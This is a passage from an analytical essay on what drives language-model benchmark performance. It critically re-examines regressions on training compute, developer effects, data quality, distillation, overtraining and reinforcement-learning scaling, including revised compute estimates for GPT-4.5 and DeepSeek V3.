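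Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32% of the variation in logits, developers for about 18% and shared progress for about 3%. The remaining 47% is specific to individual models. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute's share rises to 45%.

These percentages depend on how widely compute varies in the sample. A model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th, which corresponds to a difference of about 2.5 logits. A threefold difference in compute corresponds to only 0.4 logits, less than the standard deviation of the residuals. Compute therefore separates a small model from a very large one quite reliably, but is a poor guide to which of several competing flagship models is best.

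### How reliable the multipliers are

The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to show that these companies have any advantage over small developers. OpenAI's effect is 0.81 logits with a standard error of 0.69, so a 95% confidence interval for its multiplier runs from about 0.2 to 550. Much of this uncertainty probably comes from the slope. OpenAI's models used far more compute than those of small developers, and the regression has to subtract the benefit of that compute to estimate OpenAI's efficiency. The slope's standard error of 0.19 grows to about 0.7 logits over three and a half orders of magnitude of compute.

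The estimates for Microsoft and Nvidia look much more precise, but their standard errors are probably too small. Mertens and colleagues calculated standard errors by treating each developer as one cluster, which allows for similarities among its models. But each developer's effect depends on only one cluster, so the method can't measure how much that effect would vary by chance.

The multipliers are also calculated with a single slope for all models. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models at the median compute, the slope was 1.10 for the smaller half and 0.47 for the larger half. An effect of 0.7 logits is equivalent to about 4 times the compute with the first slope and about 30 times with the second. Additional compute may have improved scores less among large models, but errors in the compute figures could also have lowered the slope. Random errors in compute make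 a fitted slope too shallow, and the larger half includes the closed models with the least reliable figures.

The ranking of developers also changes when the regression includes only the larger models. Nvidia, which has the highest multiplier in the full sample, falls to last place, while xAI and OpenAI move up to first and second. Nvidia is 13 times as efficient as Meta in the full sample, but Meta is 22,000 times as efficient as Nvidia in the regression on larger models. The second factor comes from dividing by a shallow slope in a sample of just 61 models and is too large to be a believable measure of engineering skill. A forecaster adjusting for the developer of a future flagship model would therefore get a very different answer from the larger models than from the full sample.

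The estimate of shared progress is similarly unstable, at a factor of 1.7 for the smaller models and 51 for the larger ones. The overall factor of 7.5 doesn't imply steady improvement either. The effect was already 0.702 in the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, so the regression shows a jump around the end of 2023 and no progress after that. This agrees with the stable MMLU-Pro curve Zhang and colleagues found, since nearly all their comparisons between periods fall after the jump.

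Many of the 809 entries are also fine-tuned versions of the same base models. Mertens and colleagues gave each fine-tuned version the training tokens of its base model. They identified token counts for 211 base models, which account for 770 entries on the leaderboard. The sample therefore has far fewer independent observations of compute than entries, and base models with many fine-tuned versions have more influence on the slope. Versions of the same base model have nearly identical compute, so any difference in their scores goes into the residual.

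How a model's compute is counted can matter even more. Mertens and colleagues looked for the major-developer model that scored at least 15% on the rescaled test with the least training compute. The first to reach that score was Google's Flan-UL2, with 10^23.1 FLOP, and the one with the least compute by the end of the data was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, with 10^21.4, a 50-fold reduction. (Including small developers, they found an 8,000-fold reduction.) But Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and retraining the result, and 10^21.4 FLOP covers only the retraining. The original model had trained on 8 trillion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than Flan-UL2 used. Epoch AI includes the compute of pretrained models used as components, and by that standard Minitron 4B didn't save any compute. Both figures are useful, because a company that already has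 the large model needs only the compute for retraining, while a company starting from nothing must train the large model first.

To check whether some developers looked efficient only because they released their models late, Mertens and colleagues replaced the three periods with quarters and then with a smooth monthly trend. They also tried asymmetric S-curves. The Shapley shares and developer multipliers remained similar in each case. When they allowed the slope to vary over time, it rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the change wasn't statistically significant.

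They also repeated the analysis on MATH Level 5 with 785 models. Compute was still the largest factor at the frontier, while shared progress rose to a factor of 11 and the spread within developers to a factor of 186. These checks make it unlikely that the main results come from the choice of periods, the exact shape of the curve or a single benchmark, but they don't resolve the difference between small and large models, because each check fits the same slope to models of all sizes.

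### How much compute contributed at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. They attribute to compute 77% of the score of the best model in the first period, Llama 2 70B, and 88% of the score of the best in the last, GPT-4.5. These percentages depend on the baseline the analyst chooses, because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero. The change from one model to the other does not depend on that choice.

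The rescaled score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 logits. By the study's figures, training compute grew from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 5,000-fold. Multiplying the 3.7 orders of magnitude by the slope gives 2.9 logits, more than the whole gain. Shared progress adds 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, leaving −1.3 for the individual models. GPT-4.5 therefore scored far worse than the regression predicts for an OpenAI model with so much compute, either because it was unusually inefficient or because the compute figure is too high.

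The figure comes from LifeArchitect.ai, a website where Alan D. Thompson (not the study's co-author) publishes estimates for closed models. Thompson (2026) says he bases them on prices, available hardware, private information from labs and improvements on benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro. Regressing MMLU-Pro scores on these estimates is therefore partly circular. His estimates of training tokens also start from his parameter estimates, so a mistake that doubles the parameter estimate can also double the token estimate and quadruple the compute estimate.

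Thompson estimated that xAI's Grok-3 had 3 trillion parameters, and xAI later disclosed a matching figure. But this figure is the total number of parameters, and the compute of a mixture-of-experts model depends on its active parameters, which Thompson notes can be ten times fewer.

Hardware estimates provide a separate check on the study's figure of 4.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Each chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. Even at full speed, 100,000 chips running for 165 days would have done 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about a third of the study's figure. Using the geometric mean of each range's endpoints and a typical 40% of maximum speed gives 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

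Another estimate gives almost the same figure. In *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, Willison quotes Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who tried the model early, as saying that it used ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would mean 2.1 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI lists a lower figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10²⁵, but appears to have inferred it from benchmark scores, so using it here would also be circular.

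The next table shows the contribution of compute recalculated with each estimate, using the study's slope of 0.789 and 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama 2 70B.

| Basis of the GPT-4.5 estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth from Llama 2 70B | Logits from compute | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LifeArchitect.ai, as used in the study | 4.0 × 10²⁷ | about 5,000-fold | 2.9 | 114% |
| Chips and training time | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 310-fold | 2.0 | 77% |
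| Ten times GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 250-fold | 1.9 | 74% |
| Epoch AI's listed figure | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 76-fold | 1.5 | 58% |

With the two estimates that don't depend on GPT-4.5's scores, compute accounts for about three-quarters of the gain, instead of more than all of it. The unexplained penalty for the individual models also shrinks from −1.3 logits to between −0.3 and −0.4, which suggests that most of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency came from an error in its compute estimate. The slope might also change if Thompson's figures for other closed models are too high, and a steeper slope would give compute a somewhat larger share.

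Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the outside estimates are very uncertain, and they repeated the analysis without the 16 models that relied on them. DeepSeek V3 then had the highest score, 73.2%, and they report that compute was still the main source of progress at the frontier.

However, this check contains another compute error. The study gives DeepSeek V3 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches the 6ND formula only if N includes all 671 billion of its parameters. DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 19 times less. That is only four times the compute of Llama 2 70B, and is worth about 0.5 logits at the study's slope. The two scores differ by 1.8 logits, so compute explains roughly a quarter of the gain. (The study's table for this comparison is also inconsistent.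 It gives a total gain of 2.5 logits, but the listed parts add up to 1.2.)

If the study counted DeepSeek's other mixture-of-experts models in the same way, this would also help explain why the company came last in the table of multipliers, because assigning a developer too much compute makes it look less efficient than it is.

The share of frontier progress that comes from compute therefore depends heavily on which model is the best. The share is about three-quarters if that model is GPT-4.5 and one-quarter if it is DeepSeek V3, and each figure comes from comparing only two models. The study supports the weaker conclusion that in early 2025 one developer could reach the top score with a very large increase in compute, while another could get fairly close with a much smaller increase.

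The study also excludes ten reasoning models, including o1, because it has no data on their inference compute. Mertens and colleagues report that including them makes frontier progress less dependent on training compute, although compute remains the largest factor. The data end in March 2025, so they miss most of the reasoning models that later led the field. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. At the study's slope, a threefold increase would raise a score from 50% to only 59%. For those models, a forecaster would also have to account for improvements in post-training, which let OpenAI surpass GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less compute.

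### Why these regressions are hard to update

Extending the regressions to 2026 requires compute figures for the newest models, but most of these figures are missing. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined public records for 62 AI systems up to August 12, 2026. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed systems didn't, including every one released in 2026. The 62 systems are a selection of important ones, so the proportions may not apply to all models.

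Costa also checked which systems had a time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI agents can complete. Of the 26 systems that did, all of them closed, only seven also had a compute estimate. Another 36 systems had a compute estimate but no time horizon. Seven points are enough to fit a line, but too few to separate the effect of compute from those of date and developer, because the MIT regression has 16 coefficients to estimate.

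Leaving out models without compute figures, or filling the gaps with averages, could also bias the slope. Costa points out that disclosure depends on the developer, the release date and whether the model is open or closed, all of which are related to capability. If a company with unusually efficient methods keeps its compute secret, a regression on the remaining models will underestimate what a given amount of compute can achieve.

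Benchmarks also change. The Open LLM Leaderboard closed in March 2025, and GPT-4.5's score of 84.6% on MMLU-Pro leaves little room for improvement. To continue the series, analysts need models with scores on both an old test and its replacement. Costa compared six models on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. A difference of 1 logit on MMLU corresponded to 0.98 logits on MMLU-Pro, so the new test seemed uniformly harder. In percentage points, the slope was 1.31. The logit slope is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.79 to 1.16, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 23 models scored on both tests.

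METR's time horizons have the same problem. For seven systems measured on both versions of its test, each doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. An analyst who combined old and new measurements without adjusting for this could mistake an effect of the new test for faster AI progress.

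## Why equal training compute gives unequal models

Regressions can measure a developer effect but can't explain what causes it. Controlled experiments can, because researchers hold compute fixed, change one thing, such as the architecture or the training text, and measure the difference. Most of these experiments use small models, so the main doubt is usually whether the effect would be the same size in a large one.

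### The search for a 22,000-fold gain

The best-known estimate of how much training methods have improved comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses published losses for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, measured on Wikipedia articles or on Penn Treebank, an older corpus of news text. It fits a version of the Hoffmann formula in which each parameter and each token counts for more in later models. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

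Extrapolating this rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. The uncertainty compounds too, so the gain over those nine years ranges from about 200-fold, if halving takes 14 months, to about 3 million-fold, if it takes 5. Ho and colleagues warned that they hadn't observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data, and that they couldn't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better text. They also assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption biases the result, and Epoch AI accepts, in a review by one of the study's authors, that progress may have been up to nine times slower.

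Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the gain by experiment. They ran ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapping one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one, and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Component | Older version | Newer version | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps signals in the network at a steady size | after each block | before each block | 1.87 |
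| Optimiser, the rule for updating parameters | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |
| Position encoding, which marks word order | sinusoidal | rotary | 1.44 |
| Activation function, applied inside each block | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Learning-rate schedule | inverse square root | cosine | under 1.05 |

Multiplying the separate gains, including the step from the LSTM to an early Transformer, gives a predicted total gain of 21.7 times, but the modern Transformer beat the LSTM by a factor of 7.9. The components probably depend on one another, so that removing one from a modern design does more damage than its absence did in an old one. Adding rough estimates from other papers for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenizers raises the total to about 76, which is still 290 times too small.

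Gains that grow with scale could fill much of that gap. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, the loss above the floor fell as C^(−0.093) for the Transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows how the Transformer's multiplier depends on its compute:

M ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies M by about 2.4. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, the extrapolated gains are 352-fold from the switch to Transformers, 3.7-fold from Hoffmann's balance of parameters and data, and 2.6-fold from everything else, which multiply to about 3,360-fold. The first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms.

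This still leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, but the extrapolation is too uncertain to show that anything is missing. It extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM runs. With the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the total would be 485 if the difference between the exponents were 25% smaller and 35,860 if it were 25% larger. Researchers have also spent far less effort on scaling LSTMs than on scaling Transformers, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better.

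Gains that favour large runs may not be inevitable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers found the methods behind them because compute was growing, and that they might have found better ways to use small runs if compute had stayed fixed.

One multiplier per developer may not be enough for forecasting. Suppose a developer's recipe is ten times as efficient as a rival's at 10²³ FLOP, and the advantage grows as quickly as the Transformer's did over the LSTM. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the recipe would be 60 times as efficient. A forecaster who kept M at 10 would underestimate the developer's effective compute by a factor of six, which is more than a year of growth in frontier compute. This is an extreme case, because leading developers now all use Transformers. The exponents for the early and modern Transformers in the experiment differed by only 0.004, so the advantage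 grows by about 11% with each tenfold increase in compute.

### Architecture and tuning

Among current designs, mixture-of-experts models have a large compute advantage over ordinary (dense) models. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models at Ant Group and measured how many times as much compute a dense model needed to match each mixture-of-experts model. This ratio rose as the mixture-of-experts model used a smaller share of its experts for each token, and as the compute budget grew.

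They tested their fitted law with a model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token. It slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens, using less than a seventh of the compute. Gundlach and colleagues had assumed a gain of at most a factor of 2, based on earlier studies. The newer design may gain more because it uses only about 3% of its experts at a time.

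By contrast, the speedup from newer optimisers shrinks as models get larger. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven carefully tuned optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimisers train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best ones were up to 1.4 times as fast on the smallest models and only 1.1 times as fast on the largest.

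Many earlier claims that other optimizers were faster than AdamW had relied on a poorly tuned AdamW baseline. On a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. Two teams with the same architecture, data and compute could therefore differ by up to a factor of two in training efficiency because one chose a better learning rate. Large developers presumably tune more carefully, so this difference is probably smaller between them.

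### Data

The text a model trains on can make a bigger difference. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which every entrant used the same training recipe and changed only the dataset. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.3% on MMLU after training on 0.28 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. A model trained with the same recipe on the same number of tokens from the team's own dataset, DCLM-Baseline, scored 50.8%. On the Llama 2 slope, the difference equals 3.6 times the compute, or 5.4 times if the scores are first rescaled so that guessing gives zero.

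The team built DCLM-Baseline from ordinary web pages, and the most important step was keeping only the 10% that a simple classifier rated highest. Small changes to this filter produced MMLU scores from 35% to 44% at the same scale. The best classifier was trained on instructions with answers and on popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Classifiers trained to prefer text like Wikipedia did worse.

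Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, directly compared the contributions of data and model design. They took one public model recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Newer corpora improved compute efficiency by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. They measured efficiency using the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses aren't comparable between models trained on different text.

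Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a corpus effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. Their multipliers suggest more overlap, since the separate gains multiply to 44 but the joint gain of 1.57 a year compounds to only about 15 over six years. As in the ablations, multiplying separately measured gains would overestimate the total.

It is also unclear whether better data matters as much for large models. Llama 3 405B used nearly four million times as much compute as the largest runs in this experiment. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one needs so much text that strict filtering would mean training it on the same pages dozens of times. They add that much of the work on model design made larger runs possible by preventing training from breaking down, a benefit that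 an experiment with small models does not measure.

Another effect could work in the opposite direction. According to *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026), as models get larger, they increasingly treat documents with the same meaning as repeats, and such documents become more common as a corpus grows. A developer that removes these duplicates well might gain more from doing so at larger scales.

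The ranking of datasets is more stable than the size of the gaps between them. For *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson, Tai and colleagues trained models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes. When one corpus beat another at 150 million parameters, it also won at a billion about 80% of the time. When they repeated the largest runs with different random starting conditions and data order, the standard deviation between repeats was as high as 2 percentage points on most tasks for some corpora. Scores would therefore still vary somewhat even if all developers used the same recipe and data.

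The best training data also depends on the test. Meta's *LLaMA* (2023) reports that its 65-billion-parameter model scored a few points below the similarly sized Chinchilla on MMLU, and suggests that the reason was a much smaller collection of books and academic papers in its training data. Models trained on DCLM-Baseline did relatively poorly on code and mathematics.

### Small models trained for longer

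Some developers deliberately use more training compute than they need to reach a given loss. Larger models cost more to run, so a company with many users can save money overall by training a smaller model on more text. Hoffmann's balance is about 20 tokens per parameter. Magnusson and colleagues treat 100 as typical, and Patel and Han say frontier models may use up to 100 times the Hoffmann ratio, or 2,000 tokens per parameter.

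Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 1.5B went further. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) lists it with 18 trillion training tokens, or about 12,000 per parameter. The Hoffmann formula, with its published constants, gives a rough idea of what this costs:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

With N = 1.5 × 10⁹ parameters and D = 1.8 × 10¹³ tokens, the penalty for limited size is 0.31 and the penalty for limited data is only 0.08, so more text could hardly help. The same formula gives equal loss for a model with about 7.9 billion parameters trained on 540 billion tokens, which takes 2.6 × 10²² FLOP instead of 1.6 × 10²³. Training the smaller model takes about six times as much compute, but running it takes about a fifth as much per token.

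Milder overtraining takes little extra compute. At 100 tokens per parameter, a one-billion-parameter model uses only about 4% more compute than the formula's optimum. The calculation for Qwen goes far beyond the data Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, although *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that Gadre and colleagues found scaling laws still predictive for overtrained models. In a regression, a developer that specialises in small, heavily trained models can look inefficient because it was trying to minimise something other than training compute.

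### Synthetic data and distillation

A developer can also look unusually efficient because some of its model's capability came from another model. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to each possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the next token alone. In a related method, a strong model generates training text, known as synthetic data.

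DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of BERT's training compute. Epoch AI points out that the total compute for distillation includes training the student, running the teacher on the student's text, and training the teacher. Rules based on training compute usually count only the student's training.

*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) gives a formula for the first two of these costs:

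C = 6 × N(student) × D + 2 × N(teacher) × D

The teacher term has a coefficient of 2 because the teacher needs no backward pass. Suppose a student with 10 billion parameters trains on 5 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and becomes as capable as an ordinary model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its teacher has 200 billion parameters and trained on 10 trillion tokens, which took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

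| What the analyst counts | Compute (FLOP) | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 3.0 × 10²³ | 10 |
| As above, plus running the teacher | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 |
| As above, plus a tenth of the teacher's training | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.86 |
| As above, plus all of the teacher's training | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 0.21 |

If the developer uses the teacher for ten similar students, a tenth is a fair share, and the tenfold advantage disappears. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from experiments in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. If the teacher already existed or would serve many students, distillation beat ordinary training up to a level of compute that rose with the student's size. Ordinary training is better for a developer that would need to train a teacher for just one student.

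The multiplier of 10 still holds for a company that already has the larger model, as Nvidia did with Minitron 4B, but not for a new frontier model, which has no stronger teacher to learn from.

Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known family built with synthetic data, and they probably contribute to Microsoft's multiplier of 61 in the MIT regression. For phi-4, Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data took about 25% of the model's pretraining compute. Adding 25% to the compute of every Microsoft model would lower the multiplier only to 49. Most of the compute missing from Microsoft's total was used to train GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that wrote the text.

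Phi's developers could also have aimed their synthetic data at popular tests. *DataComp-LM* provides some evidence that they didn't target MMLU alone, since Phi-3 beat Llama 3 8B by 3.7 points on MMLU but by 11.6 points on average across 53 tasks. The comparison can't rule out broader targeting, because all 53 tasks are public tests.

The same accounting problem is part of a political dispute. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). An unnamed US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

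In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters also quotes two people familiar with Chinese developers who describe it as one of several factors. The practice is common and isn't itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models.

Neither side's account includes a measurement of how much compute distillation saved. The MIT regression can't settle the question either, because it probably uses too high a figure for DeepSeek's compute.

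### Real and apparent efficiency

A high score for little compute can also come from the test itself. The most familiar example is contamination, where test questions appear in the training data. Li and colleagues searched DCLM-Baseline for pages that contained an MMLU question and at least one of its answer options, removed the matching text and retrained the model. Its MMLU score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%. The same procedure for HellaSwag raised that score from 77.9% to 78.4%. Both changes are small enough to be noise.

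Contamination of this kind therefore doesn't explain why DCLM-Baseline did so well. But the search would have missed reworded questions, and the result is weak evidence about closed models, whose training data outsiders can't inspect.

Training aimed at particular tests is harder to measure, because better mathematics data may improve a model's mathematical ability as well as its score. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers targeted mathematics, since models from the same developer varied much more in efficiency on MATH Level 5 than on MMLU-Pro. This evidence is indirect, and the wider spread could also come from models that specialise in mathematics for reasons other than test scores. Epoch AI guesses that targeting should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models generalise to some extent, but it has no figure for the effect.

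The effect of test format is easier to see in *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery*, which compares small models' scores on multiple-choice MMLU before and after instruction tuning. Instruction tuning is a short phase of training on requests and answers that takes little compute compared with pretraining.

| Model | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
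| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.7 × 10²² | 31.2% | 45.6% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 3.6 × 10²² | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.2 × 10²² | 23.0% | 39.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.7 × 10²³ | 60.0% | 59.7% |

The Gemma base model scored below chance, probably because it couldn't handle the format. The base models of Llama and OLMo rank in the opposite order from the tuned versions. Tuning raised Llama 3.2's score by 14.4 points, which on the Llama 2 slope is equivalent to using between 4 and 12 times the compute, depending on whether the analyst corrects for guessing. Some of this gain may reflect real ability added by tuning, but Qwen and OLMo gained nothing, which suggests that their base models had already learned to answer such questions.

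Differences like these can easily affect regressions across developers. In their MATH Level 5 analysis, Mertens and colleagues combined results from Hugging Face, which showed each model four worked examples, with Epoch AI's results for 11 models, which were shown none. Their MMLU-Pro data also include scores that developers reported themselves.

### How advantages spread

Published methods are available to everyone, and the experiment by Patel and Han lets us roughly estimate their value. It used only public recipes and corpora, so a small developer that kept up with them would have become about 1.57 times as efficient each year. This estimate is low for large runs because the experiment missed gains that appear only at scale.

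A published dataset can close a gap quickly. In 2024, the year Meta released Llama 3, Li and colleagues trained a model on public data that scored 64% on MMLU. Llama 3 8B scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much compute to train. New optimisers have spread more slowly. Wen and colleagues write that large models still relied on AdamW, with Moonshot's Kimi K2 a notable exception, and they blame part of the delay on unreliable comparisons between optimisers.

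Secret methods are much harder to track. Mertens and colleagues conclude from their developer effects that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume. But their regression gives each developer one fixed effect for the whole period, so it can't show how fast a rival catches up. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that if leading companies keep enough of their methods and data secret, smaller developers' progress could slow considerably.

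Even widely known methods can favour the largest developers. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, all the improvements together increase compute efficiency about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 3,360-fold at 2023's level of compute. A university lab training small models therefore gains much less from the same methods than a large company does.

Distillation lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities without learning the methods behind them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses an estimate that the efficiency of running models at a given capability improves about threefold a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware and competition. The paper attributes most of that improvement to distillation from ever better models. This rate is close to the one Ho and colleagues found for training, but it measures how quickly developers can fit existing abilities into cheaper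 models.

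## Post-training and inference compute as further inputs

Until 2024, developers spent nearly all of a language model's training compute on pretraining, and most models answered without lengthy reasoning, so a single compute figure described a model fairly well. A single figure is no longer enough. For example, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, surpassed GPT-4.5 at tasks such as coding and search with less training compute.

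### How GPT-5 overtook GPT-4.5

OpenAI shifted its effort to post-training, especially reinforcement learning (RL). In the kind of RL that produces reasoning models, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model learns to write a long chain of thought before it answers, so it also uses more inference compute.

Before these methods appeared around September 2024, most models had about 100 times as much pretraining as post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a developer who had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could match the result with $20 million of pretraining and the same spending on post-training. The factor of ten is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between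 benchmarks. It covers only the final training run, not the experiments before it.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, because practice attempts take more compute with a larger model and OpenAI would have needed more experiments and more training problems. The industry analysts at SemiAnalysis say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, a regression on pretraining compute would predict the same capability for all of these models.

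OpenAI's published loss figures fit this account because they cover base models, without RL or chains of thought. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then clear improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards.

A shortage of chips also held pretraining back in 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs, when OpenAI had about 500,000 for all its work. Josh You didn't expect a pretraining run of that size until 2027.

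Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 GPUs for 90 to 120 days, at an estimated cost of $500 million to $1 billion. If the chips were as fast as H100s and ran at 40% of their maximum speed, the training took 3 to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If they were Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which are about 2.5 times as fast, it took 8 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Both ranges are above the 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP estimated for GPT-4.5 from its chips and training time, but they don't show how OpenAI divided the compute between pretraining and RL.

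### How performance grows with reinforcement learning

The largest public experiment on RL scaling is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time, mostly on maths problems, and fitted an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the model's pass rate after C units of RL compute, R₀ is its pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute that produces half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For the paper's recommended recipe, B was about 2 in one set of runs. With that value, a model has made 80% of its total gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

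To test the curve, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A fit to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the rest. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also predicted performance up to 45,000 GPU-hours. These fits extrapolated by factors of 2 and 2.8, whereas OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with a ten-thousandth of its compute. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. In runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while the pass rate on these test problems was still rising.

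The choice of recipe changed both the performance ceiling and how quickly the model approached it. In one recipe, calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer answers slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling, so a developer who compared the two settings in a short experiment would have picked the wrong one. The larger base model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth as much RL compute, so the return on RL also depends on pretraining.

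The return also depends on what the developer trains and tests. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted S-curves and straight lines to RL progress and found that forecast accuracy varied with the training problems and the subject of the test. They trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. Two developers could therefore end up with models that have different strengths, even if they used equal RL compute and the same problems.

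### Is reinforcement learning inefficient?

Khatri and colleagues trained on a fixed set of problems, which may be why their curves level off so quickly. OpenAI's charts for its reasoning models cover a much wider range of compute. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used these charts to compare RL with inference on AIME, a mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to only 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take about 10,000 times the compute.

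These gains are about 1.4 logits per tenfold increase in inference compute and 0.7 per tenfold increase in RL compute. The chart for o3, on another version of AIME, shows a rise from 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of RL compute, or 0.76 logits per tenfold increase. The two RL slopes are close, although both come from the same company and the same kind of test.

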